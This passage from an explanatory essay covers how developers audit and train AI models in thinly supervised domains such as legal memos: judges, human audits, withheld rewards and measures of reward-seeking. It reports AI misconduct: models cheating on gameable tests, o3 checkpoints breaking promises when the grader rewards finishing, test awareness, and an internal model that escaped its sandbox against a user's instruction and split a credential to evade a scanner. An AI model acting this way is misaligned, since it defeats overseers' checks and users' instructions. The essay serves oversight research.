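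That guarantee has conditions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies audits that combine judges with partial human checking, assumes that the audited sample is representative and that the verifier behaves consistently. Reinforcement learning can break both assumptions, because the model's outputs change and may drift towards whatever the judge overrates. The 200 grades collected last month correct for the judge's bias on last month's outputs, which may differ from its bias on current ones. The method also treats the lawyer's grades as the truth, so it keeps any mistakes in them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) shows how to calculate the number of human grades needed for a given precision, but it still treats expert ratings as the standard for tasks that require normative judgement, such as safety assessment.

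### Withholding an accurate reward

Grading memos shows how good they are, but not whether the mathematics training helped. The developer can study that question in a domain that has an answer key, by hiding the key during training. The multiple-choice science experiment proposed earlier is one example. It needs three models:

1. One trains on science with only a check of form.
2. One trains in the same way, but also receives the accurate mathematics reward.
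3. One trains on science with the answer key as its reward.

The developer then scores all three on new science questions with the key. The share of the possible improvement that came from mathematics is

$$R=\frac{q_{\text{form + maths}}-q_{\text{form}}}{q_{\text{key}}-q_{\text{form}}}$$

If the three models score 40%, 52% and 70%, $R$ is 12/30, or 0.4. A negative value would mean that the mathematics training lowered the score. The developer should repeat the test in several domains, using some to adjust the training and others only for the final measurement. Otherwise the training method may work only in the domains used to adjust it.

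A bad result is strong evidence against a recipe. If training on mathematics doesn't help with science questions, there is little reason to expect it to help with legal memos. A good result is weaker evidence for a recipe. If the recipe works in all five domains the developer tries, the calculation for clean samples rules out only failure rates above 45%, and even that assumes law is a random draw from the same population of domains.

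Law is also not a randomly chosen domain. It is thinly supervised because it lacks an answer key, which every domain in the test has. A model that has learned to produce whatever matches an answer key could do well in all five test domains and still write poor legal memos. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that nobody can directly measure generalization to a task without a way to evaluate that task.

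Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes that would bring the test closer to the real task. One is work that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. The developer could train the model on contract questions using only checks a non-lawyer could make, then have a lawyer grade the results. The other is research completed after the model's training cutoff. In law, the developer could take non-compete disputes that courts decided after that date, give the model each file as it stood before the ruling, and compare the memo's conclusion with the outcome. This comparison doesn't test the memo's explanation, and a sound memo can predict the wrong result, but over many cases it would show whether the model's stated confidence was justified.

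Withheld-reward tests can therefore help a developer choose between training recipes and reject bad ones, but certifying quality in a domain with no strong reward still requires gold labels from that domain.

### Estimates without labels

Miller and colleagues' accuracy line predicts performance on new data, but fitting it requires labels for that data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) found that when the accuracy of neural network classifiers falls on a line, the rate at which pairs of them agree usually falls on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so agreement can replace accuracy when fitting the line.

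Suppose one pair of classifiers agrees on 90% of familiar examples and 80% of new ones, while another pair agrees on 95% and 87%. After the probit transformation, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.78 and an intercept of −0.16. A classifier with a measured accuracy of 85% on familiar examples should score about 74% on the new ones. In practice, researchers would use many pairs and first check that the agreement rates fall on a line.

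*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the agreement-on-the-line method to large pretrained models. However, *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) concludes that neither the accuracy line nor the agreement line holds under every kind of distribution shift. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that naive use of agreement systematically overestimates models' accuracy on new data when they rely on a misleading cue.

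The developer should expect this error with memos. If the script has taught every version of the model to sound certain, the versions may agree because they share a fault. Moving from mathematics to law also changes the task, whereas agreement-on-the-line applies to the same task on different data. The persona line discussed earlier covers open-ended behaviour, but fitting it requires scores from both domains.

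Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If two versions of the model give opposite answers on 30% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a court would enforce a clause, then one of them is wrong each time, provided each question has a right answer. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one version is wrong on 15% or more of the questions. High agreement gives no similar guarantee about error rates. The developer could send the lawyer the memos where the versions disagree, as long as these don't count towards the random sample.

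### Testing the motive

A model may admit a gap in its research because the client needs to know, or because it expects a grader to reward the admission. Both motives produce the same memo as long as graders reward candour. In a thinly supervised domain, a model with the second motive may conclude that nobody is grading candour and stop admitting gaps.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it behaves well. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, compares o3 late in its training in technical skills with the released version. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The share of transcripts with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had only stopped writing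 down its thoughts about oversight.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, tested motive differently. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers measure this by changing the belief and checking whether the behaviour changes to match.

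They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader $G$ that rewards some feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as the users or the developer, that wants the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy's outputs show the feature, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f,\,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},\,D_f)$$

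A large positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the user's. The two sets of preferences must conflict. In early trials with documents about only one party's preferences, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so pleasing the grader was indistinguishable from pleasing the user. The documents never show an AI acting on the preferences, because the model might then simply imitate that AI. Each set of preferences took about 4,600 documents.

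To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

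The main experiment used checkpoints from o3's training in technical skills, before any safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a second test of honesty, the gap was again small early in training and large later. On harmless questions of coding style, the late checkpoint also sided with the grader more often on average than the early one, while the model's choices in conflicts between other parties changed little.

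The late checkpoint could therefore look very honest in an evaluation that appeared to reward honesty. This is a direct warning for the developer, although the evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one feature of coding style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. These results complicate the earlier finding that cheating versions of the same two models had learned a set of tricks and no general drive for reward. The documents never mentioned the tricks, yet the gpt-oss model followed the grader's preferences once it had learned them. That fits the alternative explanation that such models pursue reward broadly but are bad at discovering what earns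 it. But the model gives up nothing by choosing a particular code style, so this is weaker evidence of a drive than cheating would be.

For the memos, the developer could invent two sets of documents. One would describe a grader that rewards confident conclusions and clients who want to hear about missing information, and the other would swap these preferences. Both copies of the model would then write memos from files known to lack some information. If 85% of memos admitted this when, according to the documents, the grader rewarded admissions, and 30% did when it rewarded confidence, the grader gap would be 55 percentage points.

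A small gap on an unfamiliar model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the test was badly designed. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and models sometimes failed to use the new belief in a task even though they could state it when asked. The developer should run the same documents on a model trained to please graders, to confirm that the documents can produce a gap in legal work.

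### Random audits as incentives

An audit can also change what the model learns if its results count towards the reward. Suppose a shortcut raises the average reward by $g$, the lawyer audits each output with probability $p$, and the developer subtracts a penalty $F$ whenever the lawyer finds the shortcut. The shortcut stops paying when

$$pF>g\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F>\frac gp$$

This is Shen's penalty condition with a detector that works only on audited memos. Suppose a memo with an invented fifth citation passes the script 95% of the time, compared with 75% for an honest memo. If passing earns a reward of 1, inventing the citation raises the expected reward by 0.2. If the lawyer audits 5% of memos, the penalty must exceed 4 to outweigh that gain. A small training run that scores 15,000 memos would need 750 audits, which would take the lawyer 125 hours.

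Less frequent audits make the training signal noisier. A penalty of 4 at a 5% audit rate and a penalty of 0.4 at a 50% rate both lower the shortcut's average reward by 0.2, but the standard deviation of the penalty is 0.87 at the 5% rate and 0.2 at the 50% rate. If all eight memos in a group use the shortcut, a 5% audit rate misses all of them 66% of the time.

Wang, Du and colleagues tested this trade-off with their small models by varying how often they audited while keeping the expected fine constant. Separate judge models compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. With no audits, the trained model won 66.6% of comparisons. Auditing 2% of responses with a severe fine raised this only to 67.2%, while auditing 20% with a mild fine raised it to 71.4%. Auditing 20% used ten times as many gold scores as auditing 2%, which may also have helped. But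 auditing 5% with no fine gave only 68.0%, so the researchers attribute most of the benefit to deterrence.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a penalty that satisfies $F>g/p$ may still fail to discourage the shortcut. If one memo in a group of eight is caught and the other seven earn equal rewards, the caught memo gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as any lone failure, however large the penalty is. Each of the others gets +0.38, including any that used the same shortcut undetected.

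In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems whose ordinary tests could be gamed, and reliably checked a third of the answers that passed. An undetected cheat earned 3.5, an honest failure earned 0.5, and a caught cheat got −2.5. Being caught lowered the reward by 6 points, but with a one-in-three chance of a check, the average loss was only 2 points, less than the 3 points gained by cheating. Random audits of single answers failed, as the condition predicts. Late in training, models cheated on 46% to 56% of attempts, about the same as without audits. Using the same share of checks on groups where the fewest answers had passed cut cheating almost to zero within about ten steps. Catching cheats matters most in those groups because an undetected cheat gets its largest advantage there.

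In arithmetic puzzles, the same team raised the penalty to make up for the low audit rate. Each caught cheat lost 7.1 points. At a 28% audit rate, that made the average penalty 2 points per cheat, compared with a gain of 1. When the team removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation, cheating fell below 1%, but the models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than those trained with the targeted audits. With the division restored, 19% of late attempts were still cheats.

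Targeting groups with few passes wouldn't help much with the memos, because nearly all of them pass the script. Instead, the developer could have the lawyer grade all eight memos on a randomly chosen question. Every bad memo would then score below every good one, and no bad memo would gain from another's penalty. This suggestion is untested, and the lawyer would have time for fewer questions. That reduced coverage matters because an intervention based on audits suppresses more wrong answers when the audits can reach more of them, as Moya and colleagues found in simulations.

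Choosing outputs at random also gives the model no suspicion threshold to stay below. When Wang, Du and colleagues audited every response above a fixed threshold, slightly more responses than expected fell just below it, though this could be chance.

### What defeats an audit

An audit stops being a neutral measurement once its results guide training. Wang, Du and colleagues used separate judges because their models had already trained on the gold scores. Using an audit to choose between models also biases its results, though less. Suppose 20 versions of the memo model all have a true pass rate of 78%, and the lawyer grades 100 memos from each. The highest-scoring version will score about 86% on average, by luck alone, so the developer needs a fresh sample to measure its true pass rate.

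Training on material that resembles the test does more damage. After Anthropic trained a model on near-copies of its misconduct tests, those tests could no longer distinguish it from the model trained on advice, even though the advice-trained model did better in a broader assessment. The contrastive test may be vulnerable too. In the LessWrong discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, one reader asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training, so models have had no reason to distrust such documents.

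A model may also behave better because it identifies its input as a likely test. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that this test awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

Some failures appear only when a model works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Its user told it to post some results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to contain it, where earlier models had given up. It found one and posted the results publicly. In another case, it split a security credential in two so that a scanner wouldn't recognize it.

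OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and everything they missed was minor. But those situations had prompted the redesign, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle failures nobody has seen yet.

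Short tests can miss such failures. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong once in every 10,000 actions on average. A hundred test tasks of ten actions each have a 90% chance of showing no failures, while a single project of 20,000 actions has an 86% chance of including at least one. If the developer's model moves from writing memos to running a whole case, the lawyer has to audit entire case files, including the searches and messages that never reach the client.

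Mistakes that experts share are harder to deal with, because they affect every stage of the audit that uses the experts' grades. Bowkis and colleagues discuss this problem for AI systems that do safety research, focusing on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training for human approval on such tasks leaves mainly the errors that reviewers don't notice. Training on the lawyer's grades would have the same effect on the memos.

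Adding more experts helps only if their mistakes differ. Suppose each lawyer misses 30% of faulty memos. If their mistakes are independent, three lawyers will all miss the same faulty memo only 2.7% of the time. But if 20% of faulty memos contain an error that every lawyer misses, no panel can bring the miss rate below 20%. The lawyers would also agree on those memos, so their agreement would look like evidence of quality.

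Bowkis and colleagues point out that separate pieces of evidence can share a flaw. For example, if the same lawyers did the grading for a clean sample, a corrected judge score and a successful withheld-reward test, one shared misunderstanding of the law could undermine all three as reasons to trust the memos. Planted faults wouldn't expose that misunderstanding, because people can plant only errors they recognize. Later court rulings might, since they don't depend on the lawyers' opinion of the memo, but they arrive slowly and cover only disputes that reach a court.
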